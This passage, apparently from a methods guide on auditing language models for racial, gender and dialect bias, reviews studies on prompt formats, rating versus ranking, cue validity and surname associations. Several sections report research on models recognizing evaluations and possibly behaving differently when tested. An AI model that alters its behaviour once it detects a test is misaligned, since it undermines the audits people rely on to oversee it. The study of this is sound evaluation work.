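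Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that many models appear biased against White people because the explicit label "White" is so rare in ordinary text. They found similar irregularities for the groups usually treated as the default in gender and sexuality, which supports this explanation. But they call it a conjecture, since testing it properly would require training a model on text that labels every group equally often. One set of sentences also has a simpler explanation, though it can't explain the results for cartoonists. Phrases like "White heritage" are common in the language of White nationalists, so a negative reading of them may be justified.

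The researchers suggest testing each sentence with and without the label. Suppose a hiring model accepts 72 percent of profiles that don't mention race, 68 percent of those labeled "White" and 68 percent of those labeled "Black". The gap between the two labels is zero. But if real applications tend to mention race only when the applicant is Black, Black applicants would be accepted 4 percentage points less often than White applicants. The unlabeled profile is an imperfect stand-in for a White applicant, because the model may associate it with a mix of people.

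### Making the subject of a test obvious

A prompt can also reveal what the evaluator is studying. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether this changes the pronouns that six open models associate with physical attributes such as "bald" or "long hair". They independently varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction.

In one task, the plain prompt was an unfinished sentence about the "word" that comes to mind on hearing an attribute. Gao and Kreiss replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun" to make gender obvious. They added an instruction by turning the sentence into a question and ending with "The word is:" or "The pronoun is:". Using neither change, either one alone, or both gave four prompts. Some of their other tasks need an instruction to work, so those tasks had only the versions with one.

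They measured the change between two prompts, $C_1$ and $C_2$, with the formula

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_{C_1}(g) - P_{C_2}(g)\right|$$

where $g$ is "he", "she" or "they", and $P$ is the pronoun's share of the probability. Suppose that mentioning gender changes a model's probabilities as follows:

| | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender not mentioned | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
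| Gender mentioned | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Absolute difference | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The distance is half of 0.80, or 0.40, so 40 percent of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. For most of the six models, the average distance was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, although it had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

The distance doesn't show the direction of a change, so Gao and Kreiss also looked at each pronoun separately. When the prompt resembled a test of gender bias, "he" became less likely and "they" more likely, while the results for "she" varied between models. When Gao and Kreiss then added references to gender to the prompts of two published benchmarks, the measured bias changed and sometimes reversed.

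Not all of this is a reaction to being tested. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" is a different request from asking for a "word", so the two prompts wouldn't pass as paraphrases. Gao and Kreiss also don't claim that the models knew they were in a test. Texts that discuss gender probably use "they" more often than other texts, and a model could learn this pattern without recognizing an evaluation. Either way, a prompt that mentions bias or gender may measure behavior that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

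### Judging people separately or side by side

Marcuzzi and colleagues converted existing bias benchmarks so that each could run in two formats. The model either answered yes or no about a single person or group, or had to choose between two. They presented each comparison in both orders because models often favor the option in a certain position. Their measure, the parity gap, is the rate at which a model favors one group minus the rate at which it favors the other.

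Side-by-side questions usually produced larger gaps. On a benchmark that asks who should receive some advantage, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of about zero when it judged men and women separately. When it had to choose, the gap was 0.77 in favor of women. If $p$ is the share of choices that went to the woman, then

$$p - (1 - p) = 0.77, \qquad p = 0.885$$

so the model chose her 88.5 percent of the time. It had been told to reason step by step, and without that instruction the gap fell to 0.24.

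Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparing candidates reveals discrimination that judging them separately does not. But a forced choice magnifies small preferences. For example, a model that would score a woman 3.51 and an otherwise identical man 3.50 could say yes to both when asked about each separately, but pick the woman every time when asked to choose. A larger gap in the forced-choice format therefore doesn't mean the preference is stronger. When the text contained enough information to determine the right answer, the two formats no longer differed significantly, so the comparison matters most when candidates are almost equally qualified.

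Allowing the model to decline doesn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 70B chose "prefer not to answer" in 91.9 percent of these comparisons, but its remaining choices still had a gap of 0.33. An evaluator who reported only how often the model declined would miss that gap.

Evaluations that use free text require further choices, such as the length of the answer and the tool that scores it. Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, had GPT-2 continue sentences about women and men. One sentiment tool rated the texts about women slightly more favorably than those about men (a ratio of 1.03), while another rated them slightly less favorably (0.94).

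### A reversal between rating and ranking

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) argues that audits of the same models contradict each other because they use different formats. Lukk wrote 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, and used names to signal race and gender. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked small groups of appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

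| Compared with White names | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 places lower (not significant) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 places lower |

The models thus favored Asian claimants in one format and penalized them in the other. Both effects are small. A penalty of 0.067 places equals a drop of one place in about one of every 15 rankings.

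Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In transparent groups, the appeals were identical except for the names, which signaled race. In disguised groups, the appeals described different situations, and Lukk balanced the design so that no race appeared more often with the more persuasive appeals. The median model split the money equally every time in the transparent groups but 2 percent of the time in the disguised groups, where the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

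Lukk gives three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognized a test, they may have learned to respond this way to prompts that look like bias benchmarks, or they may have correctly treated identical appeals equally. When transparent appeals differed in the cause of the person's need, models rarely split the money equally, so the similar layout alone doesn't explain the equal splits.

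The increase to $121 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. Random variation always raises such an average, and that variation is much greater when the appeals differ and the model no longer splits the money equally. Some of the $121 could therefore appear even if the models ignored race. A negative control with names from a single group would show how much of the $121 is due to random variation.

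### A test of the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included such a control, which they call a *placebo*, when they tested whether the reversal extends beyond charitable aid. They used Lukk's 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models in hiring, lending and medical triage. Each disguised ranking contained four applications of different quality, and every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

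They found no reversal. Their main test compared the effect of a Black name on hiring ratings with its effect on hiring rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval is too wide to exclude a reversal of the size Lukk reported. None of the 36 planned contrasts remained significant after correction, which could also mean that the audit was too small.

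To find out what the audit could detect, they planted disparities in the triage rankings:

| Planted disparity, in places | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities, but the intervals for the two smaller ones include zero. Lukk's penalty of 0.067 places falls between the two smaller disparities, so this check doesn't show that the audit would have detected it.

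The equivalence tests are more informative. In the hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out a difference between Black and White names of more than 0.052 places, below their margin of 0.067. They disclose that they added most of the data for this test after seeing their first estimate. In the hiring ratings, they ruled out a difference of more than 0.084 points, just below Lukk's 0.090.

Even so, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The margin of 0.067 comes from Lukk's result for Asian names, but the ranking test in hiring compared Black names with White ones, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names. On ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage for Black names of 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the advantage Lukk found. Neither was significant after correction. When they reran Lukk's appeals on their five models,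 they found a ranking penalty of 0.064 places for Asian names and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black names. Both results are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero.

Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, whereas Lukk asked for an order of priority. A model that must rank two equal applications has to separate them somehow, and it might use the names. This may account for some of Lukk's ranking penalty. A hiring product that needs a strict shortlist would force the same choice, and Vohra and Ravikiran's study can't show how these models would make it.

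Their results show that ranking does not generally turn an advantage for Black names into a penalty as large as 0.067 places, at least for these five models in hiring with ties allowed. The audit was less precise for lending and triage, so the question remains open there.

### List position and an accidental gap

In the disguised rankings, listing an application first raised its rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the two effects did not differ to a statistically significant degree. An audit that always listed the White name first, instead of balancing the order, could therefore report a racial gap of 0.11 places for a model that ignores race.

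Vohra and Ravikiran also ran a paraphrase test on hiring, with two new wordings of the rating instruction. Under one wording, a mistake in how they had matched names with applications made Black names appear to score 0.32 points lower than White names, a far larger gap than any other racial difference in the study.

Such a mistake can happen when a program pairs items from two lists in order. Suppose it has 12 applications and 40 names, and returns to the start of each list when it reaches the end. Application 1 gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, then 9, 21, 33 and so on. Because 12 and 40 are both multiples of 4, it gets only every fourth name. If the names cycle through four racial groups in order, all of application 1's names come from the same group.

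In the paraphrase test, applications with Black names were rated 2.96 on average under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those with White names, because the Black names had been assigned to weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both instructions, the new wording changed the racial gap by −0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, and the false gap disappeared.

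This problem did not affect the main audit, because the audit paired every application with every name. It can arise when an evaluator runs a paraphrase test on a subset to save money. Before comparing groups, the evaluator should check that the applications assigned to each group had the same average score in the original audit.

### Measuring whether a model recognizes a test

An evaluator can ask a model to identify the purpose of a request. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by showing the model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier. In the forced-choice version, the model picked from five purposes, including routine processing of applications and a test of fairness or demographic bias. In the free version, it answered in its own words, and they used a keyword rule to count the answers that described a fairness or bias test.

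| Request | Forced choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from four races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighborhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised ranking, names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Disguised ranking, names from one race and gender (placebo) | 74% | 5% |

In the forced-choice question, the models probably chose "fairness test" because it was on the list, rather than because they detected a test. They chose it for most of the disguised rankings, but slightly more often for the placebo rankings, which contained no racial comparison. In free-text answers, they almost never described the disguised rankings as fairness tests.

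The free answers are also limited, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it and nobody independently checked the keyword rule. Vohra and Ravikiran treat 2 percent as a lower bound and 70 percent as an upper bound. An evaluator should ask the free question first, ask the forced-choice question in a separate session, and ask both about placebo prompts as well. The difference between the rates for the real and placebo prompts is more informative than either rate alone.

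A model can also identify tests by their format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell evaluations from ordinary conversations. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.714, but it fell to 0.622 on a second set that included casually written evaluations and ordinary requests written like benchmark questions. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it labeled almost anything in benchmark format as a test.

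A model's answers may also differ from what its activations represent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that, in each one, activations in at least some layers distinguished evaluation from ordinary use. A low rate of free answers that identify the prompt as a test is therefore weak evidence that a disguise worked.

Recognizing a test is a problem for an audit only if it changes the model's decisions, and the recognition rate doesn't measure that. For example, the ties in Vohra and Ravikiran's openly matched rankings may just be the correct response to identical applications. When the researchers turned on step-by-step reasoning for two models in hiring, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, while the recognition rate barely moved, from 64 to 62 percent. This small exploratory experiment suggests that a racial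 gap can shrink without the model recognizing the test more often.

The hiring audit shows the model one applicant at a time, which makes the comparison harder to notice. When Vohra and Ravikiran let the models answer freely, the models described none of the single applications as fairness tests. Under the forced choice, the share they identified as fairness tests ranged from 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. To see whether recognition affects a particular model's results, the evaluator can run the same names and profiles in a prompt copied from a real hiring product, with its usual instructions and surrounding text, and compare the gap with the one from the short test prompt.

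## Comparing names with other signals of the same group

Rewording a prompt or changing its answer format leaves the names in place, so a gap that remains after those changes could still be a response to the names rather than to race. To test this, the evaluator can signal the same groups in other ways, such as stating the applicant's race, writing in a dialect or adding an earlier conversation. If the gap stays in the same direction, it is less likely to come from something specific to names.

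### The multitrait-multimethod table

Personality psychologists also faced this problem, because two tests of different traits may agree only because both are questionnaires. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods each and putting all the correlations in one table, which shows whether scores agree more when they share a trait or a method.

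They explain the idea with synthetic numbers and then apply it to published data. In one of their cases, from 1934, Kelley and Krey measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty with ratings by other students and with a word-association test. Some of the correlations were:

| What the two scores share | Synthetic example | Peer ratings of courtesy, compared with other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method (reliability) | 0.89 | 0.82 |
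| Trait only | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Method only | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Scores that share only a trait should correlate clearly above zero. They should also correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method, and more strongly than scores that share only a method. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, which an evaluator can check only with three or more traits.

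The synthetic example meets the requirements that can be checked with these four numbers, but the peer ratings don't. Children whom other students rated as courteous also got high ratings for honesty, but they scored hardly any better than other children on the word test for courtesy. The ratings may have measured little more than how much the other students liked the child.

### Building the table for bias prompts

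In a bias evaluation, groups take the place of traits, and cues take the place of methods. The evaluator runs every prompt with each combination of group and cue, and once more with no cue. For group $g$, cue $c$ and prompt $j$, the change in the model's answer is

$$d_{gcj} = y_{gcj} - y_{0j}$$

where $y_{0j}$ is the answer without a cue. Each combination of group and cue then has a list of changes, one per prompt, and the evaluator correlates the lists.

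Tonneau and colleagues computed these correlations for the names, stated identities, dialect and conversations in their advice prompts. Averaged over tasks and models, they found:

| What the two lists share | Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Group and type of cue | Two name lists | 0.99 |
| Group and type of cue | Two conversation datasets | 0.92 |
| Group only | Names and stated identity | 0.84 |
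| Group only | Conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Group only | Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Group only | Average across different types of cue | 0.66 |
| Cue only | Black and White | 0.98 |

As with the peer ratings, lists that share a cue are far more alike than lists that share a group. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals identity affects the answers more than which group it signals. Stated identities separated the groups best, with a correlation of 0.89 between the Black and White lists.

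The same thing happens with whole benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and correlated the model rankings. Rankings for race bias and gender bias within one benchmark agreed more closely than rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, the multiple-choice bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. One likely reason is that a model has to reason well to notice that a question has no answer. But Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations don't prove poor measurement, because "bias" may cover several different things.

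### Why 0.98 does not show that the cues failed

Children differ in courtesy and honesty, so good measures of the two traits should diverge. We have no such reason to expect the lists for Black and White users to diverge when the model is fair. If the model reacts to the presence of a name but ignores race, the two lists will be almost identical, and under the table's criteria this desirable behavior will count as evidence against the cues.

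A biased model can produce the same pattern, even when every cue detects the bias. In this invented example, the numbers are changes from the no-cue baseline in the rate of yes answers, in percentage points:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 8 | 4 | −2 | −10 |
| Black names | 8 | 2 | −2 | −12 |
| **Gap with names** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stated White | 6 | −4 | 4 | −6 |
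| Stated Black | 6 | −8 | 4 | −10 |
| **Gap with stated race** | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The lists for Black and White applicants correlate at 0.99 when names signal race and at 1.00 when race is stated. Between the two cues, the correlation is only 0.66 for Black applicants and 0.61 for White applicants. Both cues show a disadvantage for Black applicants on prompts 2 and 4 only, even though these correlations make the cues look as inconsistent as those in the real study.

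The shared baseline is another reason for caution. Tonneau and colleagues ran each prompt without a cue three times on the two open models and once on GPT-5.2, but they ran it with 100 Black names from every list. Suppose names had no effect at all on an open model. The average over 300 answers would be precise, the baseline from three answers would not, and every list would contain the same baseline error. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one answer, two name lists would then correlate at

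$$\frac{\sigma^2/3}{\sigma^2/3 + \sigma^2/300} \approx 0.99$$

Error in the baseline alone could therefore produce the 0.99 correlation between name lists, so that figure is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. But baseline error can't explain the whole table. The conversations also had 100 Black versions per prompt, so the same error would push their correlation with names toward 0.99, but conversations correlated with other cues at only 0.70.

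Each prompt had only one dialect version, so the dialect scores are about as noisy as the baseline, and this noise lowers their correlations with all the other measures. This is why Campbell and Fiske advise judging each correlation against the reliability of both measures. In the 1934 data, the word test for courtesy had a reliability of only 0.28, so it could not have agreed closely with any other measure.

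### Correlating the gaps

Since the claim is about a difference between groups, the evaluator can correlate the differences themselves:

$$\text{gap}_{cj} = y_{\text{White},c,j} - y_{\text{Black},c,j}$$

The baseline cancels out, and so does any effect that a cue has on both groups equally. In the invented example, the two rows of gaps correlate perfectly. If the model had ignored race, both rows would be zero apart from random error. This correlation can distinguish the biased model from the fair one, which the original table could not do.

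A correlation doesn't measure the average size of the gap, which is twice as large with stated race as with names. It also can't detect a gap that is the same on every prompt, such as a yes rate 2 points lower for Black applicants, because there is no variation to correlate. The evaluator therefore also has to report the average gap for each cue.

Gaps between groups are usually small, so random error can hide real agreement. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of gaps, then

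$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

If the gaps have a reliability of 0.30 for names and 0.60 for stated race, the measured gaps would correlate at only 0.42 even if the true gaps were perfectly correlated. The evaluator can estimate the reliability for names by computing the gaps separately from two sets of names and comparing the results. If both reliabilities are high and the gaps still don't correlate, the model is responding differently to the two cues, and neither gap can be taken as its response to race in general.

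In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eleven models read transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin and assign each a police priority from 1 to 5. Two versions of each call differed in one detail about a person's religious appearance, gender or race. Across 55 combinations of model and call for each attribute, the gap in priority between the two versions in English correlated with the gap in Mandarin at 0.56 for religion, 0.45 for race and 0.30 for gender.

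The effects of the cues on the models partly carried over from one language to the other, but their size differed. The average gap for race, ignoring direction, was 0.109 priority levels in English and 0.055 in Mandarin, while for gender it was 0.079 and 0.154. Only the gender test compared two groups. The race and religion tests compared a call with the cue to one without it.

### When cues point in opposite directions

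Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, so that a ratio of 1 means parity. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1 with non-overlapping confidence intervals. They also found such reversals in eight combinations for gender. When they used the most common conclusion in each combination as a reference, 32.4 percent of the single-cue results for race disagreed with it, compared with 22.6 percent for gender.

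These figures overstate how much the cues contradict each other, because a pair of cues can count as a reversal even if one of them shows parity. For Llama 3.1's legal advice, the ratios ran from 0.950 to 1.000, so the "reversal" was between a clear disadvantage and no difference. GPT-5.2's legal advice is a better example of a reversal, with ratios from 0.959 to 1.024.

The 32.4 percent represents 23 of 71 results. Each result could favor Black users, favor White users or show parity, so a cue that showed parity counted as different from cues that showed a small gap. In two of the combinations, only three of the eight results matched the most common verdict. Names rarely differed from that verdict, partly because the three name lists counted as three separate results. Dialect differed from it in six of nine combinations, but its comparison group was standard English with no cue, so the dialect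 gap includes any effect of rewriting the prompt.

If two cues for race produce gaps that differ only in size, that is weak evidence that they measure different constructs, because models recognize some cues much better than others, and weak recognition shrinks a gap. But weak recognition can't reverse the gap's sign as long as the model infers "Black" more often from the Black cue than from the White one. A clear reversal therefore points to something else in the cues, such as how conspicuous a stated race is or the topic of a conversation.

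### Similar answers, different disparities

Cues can be highly correlated and still lead to different conclusions about bias. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested names, stated identities and earlier conversations as cues. The names and identities appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. The conversations came either from people or from a language model. Seven models gave 10.5 million answers to 1,666 questions, including medical advice, salary recommendations and moral disputes from Reddit.

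In the study by Weeber and colleagues, answers correlated at 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, higher than most of the cross-cue correlations in the other study. This is probably because they correlated the answers themselves instead of the changes from a baseline. For example, an engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a receptionist whatever the cue, and salary answers correlated above 0.98.

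The disparities between groups varied much more. For each cue, the researchers tested 24 combinations of task and attribute:

| Cue | Combinations with a significant group difference |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Conversation written by a person | 9 of 24 |
| Stated identity in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

Human conversations produced a difference in nine combinations, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of them. Conversations often led to lower scores for White users and higher scores for Black users, but stated identities reversed this on two tasks. Peculiarities of a few conversations could account for some of the significant differences, because each group had only five names or five conversations per cue and the tests treated every answer as a separate observation.

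Some cues can't signal certain groups. One study found several differences between non-binary users and others when identities were stated, but none when it used names. No set of names identifies someone as non-binary, so the researchers used names common to both men and women and relabeled that group "unisex". An evaluator should leave such results blank rather than read them as equal treatment.

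### What a conversation carries besides identity

Conversations are the most realistic of these cues for a chatbot, but they also bring in the most unrelated material. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that topic predicted advice better than demographics did. Where demographic groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by as much as $20,000.

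They then took pairs of users and measured the average difference in the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added more than $170, while changing the group added at most $14. Differences were also larger between topics than within them for the other models and question types.

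Topics differ between groups. For example, women and non-binary users talked about gender and LGBTQ+ identity more often than men did, and such conversations led to more liberal answers to political questions. But when the researchers added topic to their regressions, the influence of demographic features fell by only about 14 percent, so topic explains little of the statistical link between groups and advice.

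An evaluator who wants to measure the response to perceived race should use conversations on the same topics for both groups. One of the two datasets that Tonneau and colleagues used makes this possible, because many of its users started from the same opening message. If the claim is about the advice that different groups actually receive, the evaluator should sample conversations as they occur, because matching on topic would remove part of the difference.

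### Naming a dialect and using it

Stating an identity can hide bias or increase it. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) described two writers to ten models. One version of the prompt stated that a writer used a dialect, such as Bavarian, while another showed a passage in the dialect next to the same passage in standard German. The models matched adjectives to the writers or made decisions about them, such as which should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker.

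The decision score was the average of +1 for each stereotypical choice and −1 for each opposite choice. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 on the education trait when the prompt named the dialect, so about 96 percent of its choices fitted the stereotype. Across all models and traits, naming the dialect and using it gave significantly different scores in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming produced more bias in 88 percent of those. In the adjective task, 44 differences were significant, and naming produced more bias in 70 percent of them.

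Bui and colleagues contrast this with earlier findings that models show little bias when a prompt states a person's race but considerable bias when the person writes in African American English. The two results may not conflict, because the American studies named a racial group and the German prompts named the dialect itself. Developers train models to avoid racist statements and probably pay much less attention to prejudice against Bavarian. A closer American parallel would be a prompt stating that the applicant writes in African American English.

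Both versions of the German test also presented the writers side by side, so this format, which can magnify small preferences, doesn't explain why naming had the larger effect. But the passages came from Wikipedia, and an encyclopedia article might make its writer seem educated in any dialect, which could have weakened the stereotype in the version that showed the text itself.

### Choosing a claim when cues disagree

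When cues disagree, the safest approach is to report the gap for each one separately, with its recognition rate and confidence interval. Tonneau and colleagues recommend giving the range across cues instead of one pooled value. Averaging a gap of +3 points with stated race and −3 points with dialect would give zero, even though the model treats the groups differently under both cues.

An average makes sense when the evaluator knows how often each cue occurs in the product. If $w_c$ is the share of applications with cue $c$, the expected gap is

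$$\text{expected gap} = \sum_c w_c \times \text{gap}_c$$

For a hiring product, the figures might be (all invented):

| What suggests race in the application | Share of applications | Gap in favor of White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 80% | 0.4 points |
| Name and a college or club | 18% | 2.5 points |
| Name and a stated race | 2% | 6.0 points |

The expected gap is 0.32 + 0.45 + 0.12, or 0.89 points, which is within the one-point margin in the claim statement. But a fifth of the applications have a gap of at least 2.5 points, so the evaluator would have to publish the separate figures too. The weights apply only to this product. A chatbot whose users have long conversations with it and rarely give a surname would need different weights.

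The evaluator can also narrow the claim to the cue tested. Campbell and Fiske discuss the physicist Percy Bridgman's view that each way of measuring something defines its own concept and should have its own name. On that view, the hiring audit measures a response to names, and a test that states race directly measures something else. Campbell and Fiske separate methods less strictly and require only "some convergence, not complete congruence" between them.

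Names appear on almost every job application, so they are a sensible main cue for the hiring audit, and an employer may only need to know that the model favors these White names. To attribute the gap to race, the evaluator should repeat the audit with at least one cue that has different confounds. For example, one version of an application could list an alumni group at a historically Black college, and the other an alumni group at a similar college that most people don't associate with Black students. This would be better than a second list of names, because the Black names on it would probably also be rare and suggest a lower social class. Both versions can use the same name and list the same qualifications, so name frequency and tokenization can't cause a gap between them. If the model still favors the White applicant, and mostly on the same prompts, race becomes a much more plausible explanation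 for the gap between names.

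## Checking whether measured associations predict decisions

Many evaluations test whether a model associates a name with attributes such as poverty or a certain occupation, rather than asking it to make a decision about an applicant. Evaluators use these tests because they are short and don't depend on a particular job. The results can be used to predict how the model will treat applicants only if stronger associations tend to occur with more unequal decisions.

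### Three findings that need different prompts

A model may be able to link a name to a social status, it may volunteer the link when it could decline, and it may act on the link in a decision. For a Chilean surname, the prompts could be:

| Finding | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The model can make the link | "A person from Santiago has the surname [surname]. Divide exactly 100 points among public, subsidized and private schools to show which kind this person probably attended." |
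| The model volunteers the link | The same request, followed by "If the surname is not enough to tell, answer 'insufficient information'." |
| The model acts on the link | "[Full name] has applied for a research fellowship. Research plan: 8 out of 10. Publications: 6. References: 7. Experience: 9. Score the application from 0 to 100." |

The evaluator runs each prompt with several surnames and compares the answers. A model could associate a surname with private schools but ignore the surname when scoring applications.

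### Elite surnames in Chile

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested all three on eight models. Earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents found that surnames cluster by neighborhood and wealth, and that high-status surnames form a distinct group.

The study used ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no assigned status. To measure associations, it had each model divide 100 points among levels of university prestige, and another 100 among types of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points given to the high-status options. To measure decisions, it used 192 fictional profiles for university selection, professional hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and without a name, while the evidence stayed the same.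 Including some smaller tests, there were 1,032 prompts per model and 8,256 responses in total.

The table shows how far the elite surnames exceeded the others in association points, how often the models volunteered a status for an elite surname, and the difference in decision scores between elite and common surnames, in standard deviations (SD):

| Model | Association, elite minus common | Association, elite minus rare | Volunteered a status | Decision effect (SD) |
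|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 61.85 | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 49.85 | 100% | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | 43.25 | 75% | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | 45.35 | 0% | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 39.25 | 0% | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | 8.75 | 0% | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 10.50 | 5% | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 (not significant) | 7.85 | 0% | −0.034 |

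The rare surnames are a negative control. Elite surnames are often less common than ordinary ones, so a model that links any unusual surname with high status would also produce a gap between elite and common surnames. But it would give the rare surnames high scores too. The evaluator can calculate how much rarity alone adds:

$$\text{rare} - \text{common} = (\text{elite} - \text{common}) - (\text{elite} - \text{rare})$$

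For Gemini, this difference is 62.10 − 61.85, or 0.25 points. The largest value is 3.75 points, for Claude, and in five models the rare surnames scored below the common ones. Rarity therefore explains almost none of the large gaps. This conclusion assumes that the rare surnames are about as unfamiliar to the models as the elite ones, which may not be true because elite families appear more often in news and history books.

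The models also differed in whether they linked surnames to status when they could decline to answer. Gemini stated a status for every elite surname and for none of the others. Qwen and GPT-5.4 Mini always declined, even though their answers separated the groups by about 40 points when they had to answer. An evaluator who used only prompts that allowed declining would have concluded that these two models didn't associate the surnames with status.

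The measured associations did not clearly carry over to the decisions. Five models had effects small enough to pass an equivalence test with a preset margin of 0.10 standard deviations. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass. Only Llama 4 Maverick had a nominally significant effect, favoring elite surnames by 0.146 points on its scoring scale.

The size of a standard deviation varies between models. The published figures imply about 17 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Llama, so the margin of 0.10 standard deviations allowed a shift of 1.7 points for Qwen and 0.15 for Llama. Whether 0.10 standard deviations is small also depends on how an employer uses the scores. If an employer interviews the top 10 percent of applicants and the scores follow a bell curve, adding 0.10 standard deviations to one group's scores would raise its interview rate from 10 to about 11.9 percent.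 That increase exceeds the one-point margin in the hiring audit's claim statement. The largest effect among the five models that passed, 0.031 standard deviations, would raise the rate to about 10.6 percent.

### What a correlation across eight models can show

Across the eight models, the association gap and the decision effect had a correlation of 0.201. Abdullah X warns that this is imprecise. An approximate 95 percent interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ models is

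$$\tanh\left(\text{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $r = 0.201$ and $n = 8$, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.59 to 0.79 under Fisher's z approximation. By the same approximation, a study of eight models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.85 or more.

The sign of the correlation is also uncertain. The study correlated association gaps with raw score differences, although the models used the scoring scale very differently. Using the standardized effects in the table instead gives a correlation of about −0.19. A second analysis, across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, gave a correlation of 0.065, but these combinations aren't independent because the same ten pairs recur in every model.

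The size of the mismatch is stronger evidence than either correlation. Gemini separated elite from common surnames by 62 points, then scored applications from the two groups almost identically. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.996 with the scores the evidence warranted, so it wasn't giving every application the same score.

The design may have made surnames easy to ignore, because each main prompt supplied four pieces of relevant evidence and explicit weights for them. Neither removing the weights nor moving the name from the application to the file's metadata produced a significant difference between elite and common surnames after correction for multiple tests. The study had planned repeated runs and a version in English, but canceled them because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore cover one set of prompts, and a model might still use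 the surname when the evidence is vague.

### Earlier tests of the link

Researchers raised the same question about *word embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words in older language systems. A popular measure, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), measures associations such as whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. Many researchers assumed that reducing such associations would also reduce bias in applications built on the embeddings.

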